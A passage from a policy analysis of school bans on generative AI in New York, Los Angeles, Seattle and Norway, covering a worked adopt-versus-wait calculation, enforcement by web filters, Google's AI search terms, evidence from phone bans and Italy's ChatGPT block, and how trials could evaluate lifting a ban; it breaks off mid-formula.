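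1. **Adopt now.** The first cohort's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the tool helps, the other four cohorts gain 40 between them, which adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 to the expected total. If it harms, the system drops it and they score 0. Adopting is worth 2 + 24 = 26.
2. **Wait for one cohort.** The first cohort scores 0. The system then adopts the tool only if it helps, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24.

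Adopting wins by 2 points, which is the first cohort's expected gain.

If dropping the tool costs 15, the system bears that cost only when the tool proves harmful. The expected cost is therefore 0.4 × 15 = 6, and adopting is worth 26 − 6 = 20. Dropping a harmful tool is still better than letting four more cohorts lose 40. Waiting is still worth 24, because a system that adopts only a tool it knows to be helpful never has to drop it. The two options are equal when 26 − 0.4 × exit cost = 24, so the break-even exit cost is 5.

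If the system could never drop the tool, all five cohorts would use it whatever happened, and adopting would be worth 5 × 2 = 10. A conventional analysis would compare this with the 0 from never adopting and favor adoption, even though waiting is worth 24. In Fisher's formula, the information gained by waiting is worth 24 − 8 = 16, because adopting without it would be worth 4 × 2 = 8 for the last four cohorts. The first cohort forgoes 2 points, so the net advantage of waiting is 14, the difference between 24 and 10.

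Finally, suppose the exit cost is 15 but nobody learns anything during the ban. The first cohort scores 0, and the system faces the same gamble with four cohorts left. If it adopts then, it can expect 2 from the next cohort and 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the last three, minus 6 for the possible exit, so waiting is worth 2 + 18 − 6 = 14.

| Exit cost | Does the wait reveal the truth? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
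| 0 | Yes | 26 | 24 |
| 5 | Yes | 24 | 24 |
| 15 | Yes | 20 | 24 |
| Exit impossible | Yes | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | No | 20 | 14 |

The example shows that exit costs favour waiting, but that waiting is worthwhile only if we learn something from it. A real ban might not settle the question. With an exit cost of 15, waiting is worth 14 points plus 10 times the probability of learning the truth, so it beats adopting only if that probability is above 60%.

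The answer also depends on how likely the tool is to help. At an 80% chance, the break-even exit cost would be 30, but at 50% any exit cost would favour waiting. People who disagree about a ban may be assuming different odds. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For schools, too, finding out how much AI helps or harms probably matters more than calculating the value of waiting precisely.

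School reforms take a long time to evaluate, so it is optimistic to assume that everyone learns the truth after one cohort. If it took three cohorts and the exit cost were 15, adopting and waiting would each be worth 12. Each extra year of a ban leaves fewer cohorts to benefit from whatever researchers find, so a longer ban is not simply safer than a short one.

The example also assumes that a school system learns as much by waiting as by adopting. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people use it and build it into social and economic life. A district with a ban must therefore learn from pilots it exempts from the ban or from pupils elsewhere, and if every district waited, there would be much less to learn.

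### What makes adoption hard to reverse

Ending contracts is often the easiest part of reversing adoption. New York dropped or altered dozens of programs for its moratorium, and Los Angeles quickly switched off its chatbot, Ed. South Korea's reversal was harder because publishers had invested in a national programme at the government's request. A district may also not know which AI tools its schools use. Whiteboard Advisors' June newsletter, *What We're Reading* (2026), reported that Portland's school board had voted unanimously to stop buying generative AI software until staff listed what schools were already using.

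Devices tie schools to a supplier for longer. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Google's products spread widely because it offered schools discounted Chromebook laptops and free classroom apps. The National Education Policy Center quotes a newspaper report on "Chromebook remorse" about schools in four states that bought a device for every pupil and are now reconsidering how heavily they use them. A school can drop AI and keep its laptops, so the devices themselves do little to make dropping AI harder, but they give the supplier an easy way to introduce its next AI feature.

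Embedded AI features can be harder to remove than separate products, because the supplier decides whether a school can turn them off. Frederick County, another American school district, let middle and high-school pupils use Google's Gemini this autumn with a teacher's permission. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026) reports that teachers could not disable Gemini on pupils' devices, one of the concerns that led the school board to ban AI in October. Officials had chosen Gemini because it was the only tool they evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards. Google's new terms for its search engine pose a similar problem for schools.

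Teachers can lose old skills as they adopt new ones. Some teachers in Estonia said AI had helped them change how they teach, and a change like that could be hard to reverse after several years. So far, though, some teachers have gone back to older methods without much trouble. Justin Reich told Boryga that a growing number are returning to composition notebooks, and that universities are bringing back "blue books", the booklets in which students handwrite exams. Andy Smarick, who gave a university class a blue-book exam last summer, says all the students did well, though they complained of sore hands.

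The teachers and students in these examples had worked without chatbots before. A teacher who trained after 2022 may have no earlier method to go back to, like the Californian teachers in 1995 who had known only progressive reading methods.

Pupils' habits may be harder to undo. Brookings reports that Estonian students' habit of asking AI first reduced their contact with teachers. Some students worried that finding answers quickly left them less practice at communicating and solving problems together. Such habits might fade within weeks of losing the tool or last for years. The learning trials can't show which, because taking AI away for a test measures what pupils have learned, not how they would work after a month without it.

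After schools stop using AI tools, the largest remaining harm could be learning that children missed at a particular age. If AI damages early reading, England's phonics results suggest that most children might catch up once schools remove it, but those with the least help at home might not. In Tennessee's pre-kindergarten study, by contrast, the losses were still growing years after the children had left the programme. Neither study involved AI, so they give only a rough range of what could happen.

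### What makes a ban hard to reverse

A ban can also deprive a cohort of learning that it never makes up, for example by taking away early help with reading. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. A government has to consider both the unrecoverable money it may spend by acting too soon and the irreversible warming it may allow by waiting. Judging by the Khanmigo trial, the average middle-school pupil would lose little from a year without an AI maths tutor, but a child who lacks a good substitute could lose much more.

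Teachers under a ban lose practice in teaching with AI, and few were well prepared to begin with. Reich told Boryga that all of the nearly 100 teachers he had interviewed about AI wanted clear policies and training. In preliminary results from his survey, only about one teacher in 20 reported really good training or a really good school policy.

However, a one-year ban probably sets teachers back less than this suggests. Reich says that getting a chatbot to produce something is easy, but judging the result is hard and takes knowledge of the subject. Teachers and pupils can keep building that knowledge without AI. Teachers in New York and Los Angeles can still use AI to prepare lessons. Brookings describes a Dutch programme in which teachers, researchers and technologists develop tools together, including one that warns when a primary pupil may struggle with handwriting. Teachers could do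 much of that work while pupils are barred from chatbots.

Campaigns are likely to be a bigger obstacle to lifting a ban. The New York moratorium coalition was pleased with the city's policy but told Mills Rodrigo it was concerned about the high-school pilots and the looser rules for staff. Martina Meijer, a teacher in the coalition, wants more restrictions for teenagers because she fears they will use chatbots as free therapy. The pilots are one of the few ways the city could learn whether to lift the ban, so if a campaign stopped them, it would be harder to end the ban on good evidence.

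The opposition is broad. In Education Next's *Ed “Techlash” Is in Full Swing*, Rick Hess notes that Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, and the head of the American Federation of Teachers both oppose large technology companies. Brookings cites a finding that 83% of American parents think children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI. A parent could agree and still want a supervised AI tutor, so the finding doesn't show support for a ban, but it gives politicians a reason to be careful about lifting one.

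Some opponents of AI in schools would not change their minds even if trials went well. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah et al., 2026) calls for schools and universities to accept refusal of educational technology as a legitimate practice. Someone who objects to the companies, or to the place of machines in teaching, has no reason to drop that objection because an AI tutor raises maths scores. There is also pressure to lift bans. Some parents in Frederick County fear that its ban will leave their children less prepared for college, and technology companies can afford to lobby.

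The worked example left out the cost of lifting a ban. A school system that waits incurs that cost if the tool turns out to help, which has a probability of 0.6. If lifting the ban costs 15, the expected cost is 9, and waiting is worth 24 − 9 = 15, less than the 20 from adopting with the same exit cost. Waiting is better only if lifting the ban costs less than about 6.7. People who want to wait because AI is hard to remove therefore also need a ban that is easy to lift.

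### Policies change faster than habits

Official policy has so far changed quickly in both directions. New York and Los Angeles began to ease their first blocks on ChatGPT within eight months, and in 2026 New York went from permissive draft guidelines to a moratorium in less than six months. The Frederick County board first considered a ban only for younger pupils, then voted 6–1 to cover every grade. It had let older pupils use Gemini only weeks before the vote.

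These reversals suggest that a recent rule is easy to change in either direction if few school practices depend on it. But the current bans will probably be harder to lift than those of 2023, because campaigners have now organised to support them. New York lifted its ban on ChatGPT in 2023 before anyone had published a good trial of the tool's effects on pupils, so a quick reversal does not mean that officials had learned anything.

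Phones are a useful guide to what happens to habits when school rules change. Bloomberg (2025), in *AI won't give American children the education they need*, says that New York saw positive results when it removed phones from schools nearly 20 years ago, though he was mayor at the time and is judging his own policy. The city lifted that ban in 2015, and New York State imposed a new one in 2025. Teenagers kept their phones throughout and went on using them outside school.

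Habits of using AI may be just as durable. A school can stop pupils from opening a chatbot in class tomorrow, but those used to asking one for help with essays can still do so at home. Imposing or lifting a ban may change their school day much more than it changes how they study.

Reich suggests that schools could make policies easier to reverse simply by admitting at the start that they are experimenting. He thinks phone bans would have met less resistance if schools had said when phones first arrived that they did not know whether the devices would help. The same advice applies to bans on AI, because an official who has called a ban an experiment can lift it without admitting a mistake. That will be much harder for an official who has told parents that AI damages children's minds.

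### Have societies often rolled technologies back?

Asked on the podcast whether a two-year moratorium on AI in schools was still possible, Smarick answered that "it is never too late". He said that societies have often encountered a new technology, realised that something was wrong, and either rolled it back or put "guardrails" on it. His examples were medical interventions, cloning, eugenics, atomic weapons and nuclear power.

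The examples show that a technology's spread is not inevitable, but few of them are rollbacks. Governments restricted human cloning before anyone had cloned a person, so they had nothing to undo. Treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine countries still have them. Nuclear power is a better example, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but that took decades and many other countries kept theirs. Smarick also counts guardrails, not just rollbacks, so almost any regulated technology supports his claim.

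Most of these technologies were easier to control than chatbots because few people could supply them. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, and regulators can withdraw a drug through its manufacturer and the doctors who prescribe it. A pupil needs only a phone to use a chatbot. Eugenics was largely a state policy, so governments could stop it by changing their own laws. But by then American states had sterilised tens of thousands of people, and ending the policy could not undo that.

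Smarick also provides a counterexample to the claim that it is never too late to reverse course. He thinks society let children have social media and realised only ten years later that it should reconsider. If the claim were true, that delay should not have mattered so much. His stronger argument is that waiting makes a rollback harder and lets more children come to harm first, as Collingridge's dilemma also predicts.

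Phones are a closer precedent for AI tools than any technology on Smarick's list because, like chatbots, they belonged to pupils and were part of their daily lives before most schools restricted them. Friedler and Turner Lee argue that schools should act sooner on AI, because researchers, parents and teachers took years to recognise the risks of phones. School phone bans show that schools can remove a popular technology from the classroom even after nearly every pupil has it.

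But a phone ban achieves most of its purpose if pupils put their phones away during lessons, and a teacher can usually see whether they have. Much of the worry about AI concerns essays and problem sets that pupils do at home, where a teacher sees only the finished work. Smarick thinks detecting AI use is a technical problem that schools can solve "darn well", if not perfectly. His confidence is more justified for work done by hand in class, as his own students did, than for homework. Schools can therefore still reverse most of their purchases and much of what happens in lessons, but past rollbacks give little reason to expect that they can reverse pupils' use of chatbots at home.

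## What happens when a ban is in force

New York told its schools about the moratorium only eight days before term began. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that key details, including which tools the ban affected, were still unclear. According to *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026), officials did not name the 38 programs the city was dropping or altering. Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that schools might have other AI tools, because companies add AI to existing software through updates. He asked suppliers to tell the city when they do.

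Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, wanted the city to start "at the source" instead of leaving schools to work out afterwards whether their software complied. His complaint is fair, because a teacher who has used the same reading program for years has little reason to check whether an update added a chatbot.

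### How a school blocks a chatbot

Schools enforce a ban mostly through web filters and account settings. When a pupil opens a page, a web filter looks up its address in a list that the filter company maintains, sorted into categories such as gambling or AI tools. If the district has blocked the page's category, the page does not load. A filter on the school's network works only in the building, but one installed on a laptop also works at home. Either can miss a new chatbot until the filter company finds and classifies it.

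Account settings control the services that come with a pupil's school login, so an administrator can switch off Google's Gemini for every pupil at once. Each supplier sets its own default. Until August, the Gemini feature in Google Classroom, where many pupils collect and hand in work, was on only for students aged 18 or over. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google then opened it to all ages in districts that had already given pupils other access to Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot stays off for pupils until an administrator turns it on, and then only for those aged 13 or over. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude.

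Google says it announced the change in June and that districts can turn Gemini off at any time. But Michael Martin, a high-school principal in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. His school had Gemini switched off because its teachers were not trained to use it.

A block can be uneven, as in Seattle. *Seattle Public Schools blocks YouTube, Minecraft, Gemini* (Dowling, 2026) reports that on 4 November the district said it would block Gemini and other generative AI tools for pupils from the following Monday. Parents rallied outside its headquarters the same day to demand a full moratorium on generative AI, which administrators seemed unwilling to adopt, according to *SPS Digs In As Community Demands Tech Policy Change* (Cruickshank, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the district had accepted a $75,000 grant from Microsoft and three years of Copilot for staff and high-school pupils, according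 to *SPS Takes Microsoft Money to Push Generative AI in Classrooms* (Worobec and Cruickshank, 2026).

Cruickshank describes the November ban as covering Google's AI tools, so Microsoft's Copilot may still be allowed. If so, Seattle teenagers can use Copilot on a school account but not Google's chatbot, and no learning trial supports treating the two differently.

A district can also take away pupils' devices. Clarridge (2026) reports in *Seattle schools are pulling back on classroom tech* that Seattle is removing some pupils' laptops. New York's screen limits already keep individual devices away from its youngest pupils, so the AI ban adds little for them in the classroom.

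| Where a pupil tries to use AI | Can the school block it? |
|---|---|
| School laptop in class | Yes, if the filter recognises the site or the service depends on the school account |
| School laptop at home | Yes, if the filter runs on the laptop itself |
| Own laptop with a school login | Often, because some settings travel with the account |
| Own laptop with a personal login, on school wi-fi | Partly, through the network filter |
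| Own phone on mobile data | No |
| AI summary in a permitted search engine | Not reliably without the supplier's help |

### AI inside a search engine

New York's moratorium covers embedded AI features. By early November, two months in, the city had disabled Gemini and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, on the Chromebooks it issues to pupils. But AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above ordinary search results, still appeared, and the city was asking Google to turn them off, a spokesperson told Gould (2026, *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*).

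Schools can easily block a chatbot that has its own web address. Google's AI summary appears on the same page as the search links, so a filter that blocks the page also blocks the search. Browser software may be able to hide the summary, but it may stop working whenever Google redesigns the page.

Los Angeles at first told pupils not to interact with AI search summaries, but Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that pupils can hardly "unsee" an answer at the top of the screen. By late November the district had blocked AI features in Google's products, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). It made no formal announcement, and a parent campaigner said the move surprised families, as the original block had in September. Seattle's block also covers search summaries, according to Mills (2026), in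 *Seattle Schools AI Ban Covers K-5 After Safety Concerns*. Districts can apparently block the summaries, even though Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, had written that nobody could turn off the AI in Google Search.

The summaries matter because they can do schoolwork. Torney's employer, the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, gave Google's search AI 180 homework assignments, and it completed all of them. That result covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so it does not show how many assignments a pupil could finish with AI Mode switched off.

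Google's new terms will take effect early in 2027. Search, Gemini and Gemini Notebook will be off by default for pupils, and schools will choose which to turn on, but Search will come only with its AI features. Google says the change gives schools more choice, and it plans to redesign the features to guide pupils through problems instead of giving quick answers. In the Turkish trial, pupils given hints did much better than those given answers, so the redesign could be an improvement, but it would not satisfy a rule that forbids all generative AI.

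Google says that search and AI are too closely integrated to separate. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, told Gould that a rival search engine, DuckDuckGo, lets people opt out of AI. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, suspects a legal motive. She told NPR (*Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, 2026) that a court recently dismissed publishers' lawsuits after treating Search and AI Overviews as one product, and that an off switch for schools would be evidence that they are separate. Antitrust experts whom NPR consulted were not fully convinced by her theory but did not rule it out.

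Whatever Google's motive, a city that keeps to its ban may have to find another search engine. Leaving Google altogether would be much harder. New York has 1.3 million Chromebooks, and its teachers set work through Google Classroom. Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on the city's education contracts, wants future contracts to stop companies from changing software the schools have already bought without permission. That would also help with the updates that worry Samuels. Google may yet retreat, since pressure from district leaders and policymakers was still growing in December, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*

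Search is only the most visible case. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI now runs some predictive text. Design programs such as Canva use it to suggest layouts, and many websites pupils use for research contain AI-written text. Lee thinks districts that announce a "ban" probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem. Targeting those tools would be sensible because they take away the most practice, but New York's written rule is broader.

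### Phones and homework

Martin, the Ohio principal, told Jiang that nearly all his students already had Gemini on their phones. New York and Los Angeles keep phones away from pupils during the school day, which helps enforce an AI ban in lessons. But Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that after school, pupils can use personal devices and accounts that the district does not control.

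New York relies on discipline for work done at home. Its education department treats cheating with AI like plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told Gould that such cheating was widespread but hard to prove. Samuels promised clearer "detection mechanisms" and asked parents to help.

Detection software could make a ban worse for some pupils. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 language-test essays by non-native English speakers through seven AI detectors. On average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made few such errors on essays by American eighth graders. Detectors have changed since then, but a school that relies on one should test it on its own English learners' writing before suspending anyone.

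Nobody yet knows whether the bans have changed how much pupils use AI. Some may use it less because school no longer treats it as normal. Others may use a general-purpose chatbot at home instead of the supervised tool their school has withdrawn, which would be worse. It is also too early for evidence on learning, since New York's state tests take place in spring. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether the AI ban caused any change in scores, because the city limited screen time at the same time.

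### What school phone bans did

Until such results exist, the nearest evidence comes from phone bans. In 2025 the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district that had banned phones throughout the school day two years earlier. They used data on phone activity inside school buildings to compare schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. If the ban had an effect, results should have changed more in the heavy-use schools.

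Suspensions rose sharply, especially among Black pupils, then began to fall after the first year. Test scores improved only in the second year, by roughly one percentile, or about 0.03 standard deviations for a pupil in the middle of the group. Unexcused absences also fell, which may account for much of the gain in scores.

The Florida results suggest that New York's timetable may be too short. An evaluator who reported after seven months would have seen the extra suspensions but missed the better scores. The results also show that enforcement can fall unequally on pupils, which is a particular risk if schools punish AI use that they can't prove. The size of the gain is weak evidence about AI bans, because a phone ban removes a distraction and may make pupils more willing to attend, whereas an AI ban removes a tool that can do the work or help with it.

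The British SMART Schools study, which Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham published in 2025, compared pupils at 20 schools that restricted phones with pupils at 10 that allowed them. It covered 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15. Those in the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, and about 30 minutes less on social media. But the researchers found no clear difference in mental wellbeing or in total phone time, including use outside school, on weekdays or at weekends.

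The study observed schools at a single point in time, and the schools had chosen their own policies, so it cannot prove that the rules had no effect. But it shows that a rule can work at school without making much difference to a child's day as a whole. An AI ban could easily follow the same pattern, and homework makes this a bigger problem for AI than for phones. A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay in the evening loses the practice the essay was meant to provide, while one who scrolls through videos has still done the day's lessons unaided.

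Alp Sungu, Pradeep Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges, some of whom had to hand in their phones before class. Collecting phones raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations on average, with larger gains among weaker students. An earlier English study by Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy also found that low achievers gained most when schools banned phones, but researchers who repeated the analysis in Sweden found no effect. The Indian trial is good evidence that enforcing a phone ban in the classroom can improve results there, but its participants were adults, and collecting a phone at the door is far simpler than keeping AI out of an assignment.

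### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is one of the few places where researchers have measured what people do when they suddenly lose a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after changing its privacy practices.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of Italy's block, the Italians' output fell by around half relative to the others', then recovered. Meanwhile, Google searches for tools to get around such blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

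The timing suggests that some Italians found a way round the block within days. It does not prove that workarounds caused the recovery in output, because people may also have gone back to older ways of working or switched to another AI tool. The searches also don't show how many people went on to use a workaround.

A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that the effects differed by experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The result for beginners offers only limited support for school bans, because the study looked at adults writing software over a short period and did not test what they had learned.

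Italy's block was in one way stricter than any school's, because the supplier refused to serve the whole country. A pupil in Los Angeles can get round the district's filter at home by using a personal phone or laptop, without special software. Rising interest in such software is therefore likely to be a poor measure of evasion in schools, since much of that evasion would not require it.

### Do poorer pupils lose more?

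Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise called New York's policy a knee-jerk reaction. According to Whiteboard Advisors, he argues that affluent children will learn AI at home regardless, so the ban will hurt the city's poor children. Erin Mote, who runs the education non-profit InnovateEDU, argues in a Forbes column that prohibition is an absence of governance.

The best American figures on use by income support only part of this. In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17. In households with incomes of at least $75,000, 62% used ChatGPT, compared with 52% in poorer households, a real but modest difference. Poorer teenagers were twice as likely to use Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters (14% against 7%).

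These figures cover use anywhere, not just at home, and do not show what teenagers learned from it. They suggest that the inequality Brizard fears is less about access than about guidance. A parent who uses AI at work can show a child how to check its answers, while children without such a parent depend more on school for this. If guidance is the main problem, lessons about AI would address much of his concern even during a ban, at least for the pupils who get them.

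Supporters of bans reply that access to a tool is not itself a benefit. An experiment with home computers supports this. In 2013 Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson reported on 1,123 pupils in 15 Californian schools who had no computer at home. They gave free computers to a randomly chosen half. By the end of the school year those pupils were using computers much more, but their grades, test scores and attendance were no better. A computer in 2013 could not tutor a child, so the result doesn't show what a good AI tool would do, but it is a good reason not to count logins as progress towards equality.

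Supporters also argue that unproven tools may do most harm to weaker pupils. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in schools, calls the high-school pilots a way to "outsource labor to AI instead of the teachers". If schools with too few good teachers used chatbots to fill the gap, poorer pupils would get the cheaper substitute. The trial evidence that weaker pupils are harmed most is suggestive at best. The AI lessons in Sierra Leone mainly helped pupils who were already good at maths, which could widen the gap between pupils without harming anyone. But in Turkey, giving teachers a chatbot lowered scores among the pupils of weaker teachers.

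Both sides can therefore be right, because the effect on poorer pupils depends on which use of AI a ban ends. They would probably lose more than other pupils if it ended well-taught lessons with AI, because they have fewer ways to replace them, but they would lose little, and might benefit, if it ended unsupervised use of a general-purpose chatbot. Few American pupils seem to have been getting well-taught lessons with AI before September, since so few teachers had good training in it. The bans have therefore probably taken less from poor children than Brizard suggests. This could change if private schools and richer suburbs learn to teach well with AI while the large cities wait.

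### Pupils who rely on assistive tools

Some pupils use AI to access lessons. Klein notes that some translation and text-to-speech programs use generative AI. So does some predictive text, which pupils who struggle to write or spell often use. A filter can't distinguish a child who uses such a tool to avoid writing from one who can't write without it.

New York's exemptions cover most of the obvious cases, but staff have to apply each one. A block usually applies to every pupil by default, so staff must identify the child, decide whether the tool counts as necessary and ask the district to restore access. Lee expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which nobody is sure whether a tool is allowed. A child with a clear disability plan and a persistent parent will probably regain access quickly, but a child still waiting for an assessment has no plan for the school to consult.

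The Los Angeles restriction applies to all students, but a student whose disability plan names an AI tool still has a strong claim under federal law to keep using it. English learners have a weaker claim, because their right to language support does not usually guarantee them a particular program.

Teachers can make up for some of what these pupils lose. New York still lets them use approved AI to translate materials, though not to develop special education plans, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*. A newly arrived pupil can get a worksheet in Spanish or Bengali, but that doesn't help the pupil follow a classmate's question or ask one, and a teacher with 30 pupils can't translate every exchange. A live translation tool helps that pupil far more than the average effect of AI on test scores would suggest, and going without it for a few days while staff process an exemption is a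 loss.

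## How a temporary ban can end

An exemption restores a tool to one pupil at a time. A moratorium can end for everyone automatically on a set date, by a decision after a scheduled review, or once AI tools meet stated conditions. New York, Los Angeles and Norway have all promised some kind of review, but none has publicly said what result would lead it to let younger pupils use AI again.

### Expiry, review and conditions

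A rule with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it. This keeps a temporary ban from becoming permanent through neglect, because its supporters have to make their case again. But the date may arrive before anyone has learned anything new. Expiry also doesn't restore access to the tools by itself. An administrator still has to unblock the sites in the web filter, and a district that cancelled a contract has to sign a new one.

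A scheduled review requires someone to look at the evidence by a set date. It works badly if the reviewers disagree or still know too little, which is likely after one year because school reforms take a long time to evaluate. The policy should therefore state what happens to the ban if the reviewers can't agree. A deadlock favors the ban's supporters if the ban continues until the reviewers agree to lift it, and its opponents if it expires unless the reviewers agree to extend it.

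A ban with conditions can end once officials check that the conditions have been met. Italy's block on ChatGPT ended quickly because the regulator objected to privacy problems that OpenAI could fix. New York has treated some classroom software similarly. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the city's list of flagged products in October, after more than a month of requests. The list includes widely used reading and maths curricula, assessment tools, and a chatbot that the education department had built. Several companies insisted that their products contained no prohibited AI and did not know why the city had flagged them. A handful had switched off their AI features and received permission to operate.

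That condition is easy to check, but it lets a product return only without its AI. A condition for allowing the AI itself would have to concern learning or safety, and New York has not set one.

### What the three school systems have said

Mamdani called the moratorium "a finite one-year policy" when he announced it (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). A reporter asked why he had chosen one year when campaigners wanted two. He said the city needed time to evaluate the policy and would extend or amend it depending on feedback from principals, teachers and pupils, and on results that he did not specify.

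The Technology in Schools Coalition has to deliver its recommendations in April, before end-of-year exams and before the meetings Mamdani promised to hold with teachers, parents and others when the school year ends. The coalition only advises, so unless the city changes the process, the mayor and chancellor who imposed the ban will decide what follows it.

Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school pupils, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. It is reasonable to distrust company research, but if he discounts all of it, somebody else has to pay for studies of those pupils. The city's own pilots are all in high schools, so they can't show whether to lift the moratorium for the children it covers.

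Evidence may not decide how the moratorium ends. The education-technology researcher writing in Vital City points out that no major study appeared between New York's permissive draft in March and its moratorium in September. The politics changed, and could change again before next September.

Google's new search terms have complicated the review. On 3 December Samuels said that the city had found a way to turn off the AI features in Google Search for now and was considering other search engines, as Zimmer reports in *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026). He gave no date for a decision. He said, "We will not budge on our values." He was talking about Google, but officials who defend a ban as a matter of values will find it harder to lift the ban in response to a test result.

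Families in Los Angeles had expected to be consulted before any ban. Dale (2026), in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*, explained to parents how they could help the new committee decide, just before the district revealed that it had already blocked the tools. Both experts and pupils have had mixed reactions since then, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026). The survey the district announced in November will show what parents, pupils and staff want, but not whether children learn more with AI or without it. Because the restriction covers every grade, the district cannot compare its own classrooms and will need evidence from elsewhere, perhaps New York.

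Norway's policy has no end date, so whether it ends depends entirely on the education directorate's continuing review. Its one condition is that pupils in years 8 to 10 may use AI once their teachers are competent to supervise it. A school could meet that condition without anyone knowing whether the tool helps. National test scores won't settle that question either. The AI policy follows a 2024 smartphone ban, which itself followed a broad fall in scores, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026). If scores now recover, the government will not be able to tell which measure caused the recovery.

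### What New York's pilots can show

The five high-school pilots are the only part of the three policies that looks like an experiment. Each pupil may take part in only one pilot. New York City Public Schools says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan", but its description of the pilots doesn't mention a comparison group or a test that pupils take without the tool.

Schools join the pilots by applying, which makes it difficult to compare them fairly with other schools. Any high school may apply, and the district considers each application separately. The city invited principals to apply this autumn, according to AIM for NYC's *Rapid Response Organizing Call*, a notice from the campaign that had sought the moratorium. A principal who applies probably has keener teachers, or more spare time, than one who doesn't. If pupils in the pilots do better next summer, nobody will know how much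 of the difference existed before the pilots began.

Vital City's contributor wants the city to publish the outcomes it will measure, the data it will collect and the names of its research partners. The moratorium's campaigners also complain that the policy lacks metrics for evaluating tools, Mills Rodrigo reports. For Quill, the reading and writing tool, the researcher would start by checking whether classes use it for 15 minutes a week and whether pupils are thinking or just clicking through tedious exercises. The city could then compare the pupils' reading scores with those of similar classes without Quill, and their essays with essays written in 2023 for the same assignments.

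These are sensible checks, and observing lessons would quickly show if nobody uses a tool. But "similar" classes may still differ in whatever led one school to apply and another not to. The 2023 essays are also a doubtful baseline, because ChatGPT was already available and pupils may have used it to help write either set.

Pupils also spend little time on Quill. A class that started in early November would have had about five hours of it by the time the coalition reports, and any effect on general reading ability would probably be too small to detect. The researcher expects Playlab, with which pupils and teachers build their own AI applications, to have little effect on test scores, and suggests judging its projects against what employers look for. Edia, the maths coach, is for use in class and never for homework, so its pilot won't show what happens when pupils use it unsupervised.

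The city can still use the pilots to find out whether the tools are practical, what pupils do with them and what goes wrong. To find out whether pupils learn more with the tools, it would have to choose the schools differently.

### Lifting a ban by lot

A school system that reopens AI tools to pupils will probably do it in stages, because it has to train teachers and sign contracts. If it chooses the first schools by lottery, the schools still waiting become a comparison group. England's staged phonics programme left doubt about whether the early schools were different to begin with, and a lottery would remove most of that doubt.

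Suppose New York decided next summer to let middle schools use one AI maths tutor. It could proceed as follows:

1. The city asks which schools are willing to use the tutor and collects their pupils' earlier test scores.
2. It draws half of these schools by lot to start in September 2027. The others keep the ban for another year.
3. In spring 2028 all the pupils take the same maths test, without AI.
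4. The city compares the two groups, including every pupil in the schools it drew, whether or not they used the tutor.
5. If the results are good enough, the other schools start in September 2028.

Counting every pupil matters, because dropping those who ignored the tutor would leave only the keen ones in one group.

As in the Reading Recovery trial, nobody could measure the tutor's long-term effect once the waiting schools had it too. The city could avoid this by letting those schools start only with pupils who enter in 2028. The pupils already there would never get the tutor at that school, and researchers could follow both groups for years.

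### How many schools a trial needs

The number of schools depends mostly on how small an effect the city wants to detect. For two equal groups of schools, the total number needed is approximately

*J* = 4 × 7.85 × (1 − *R*²) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*] ÷ *d*²

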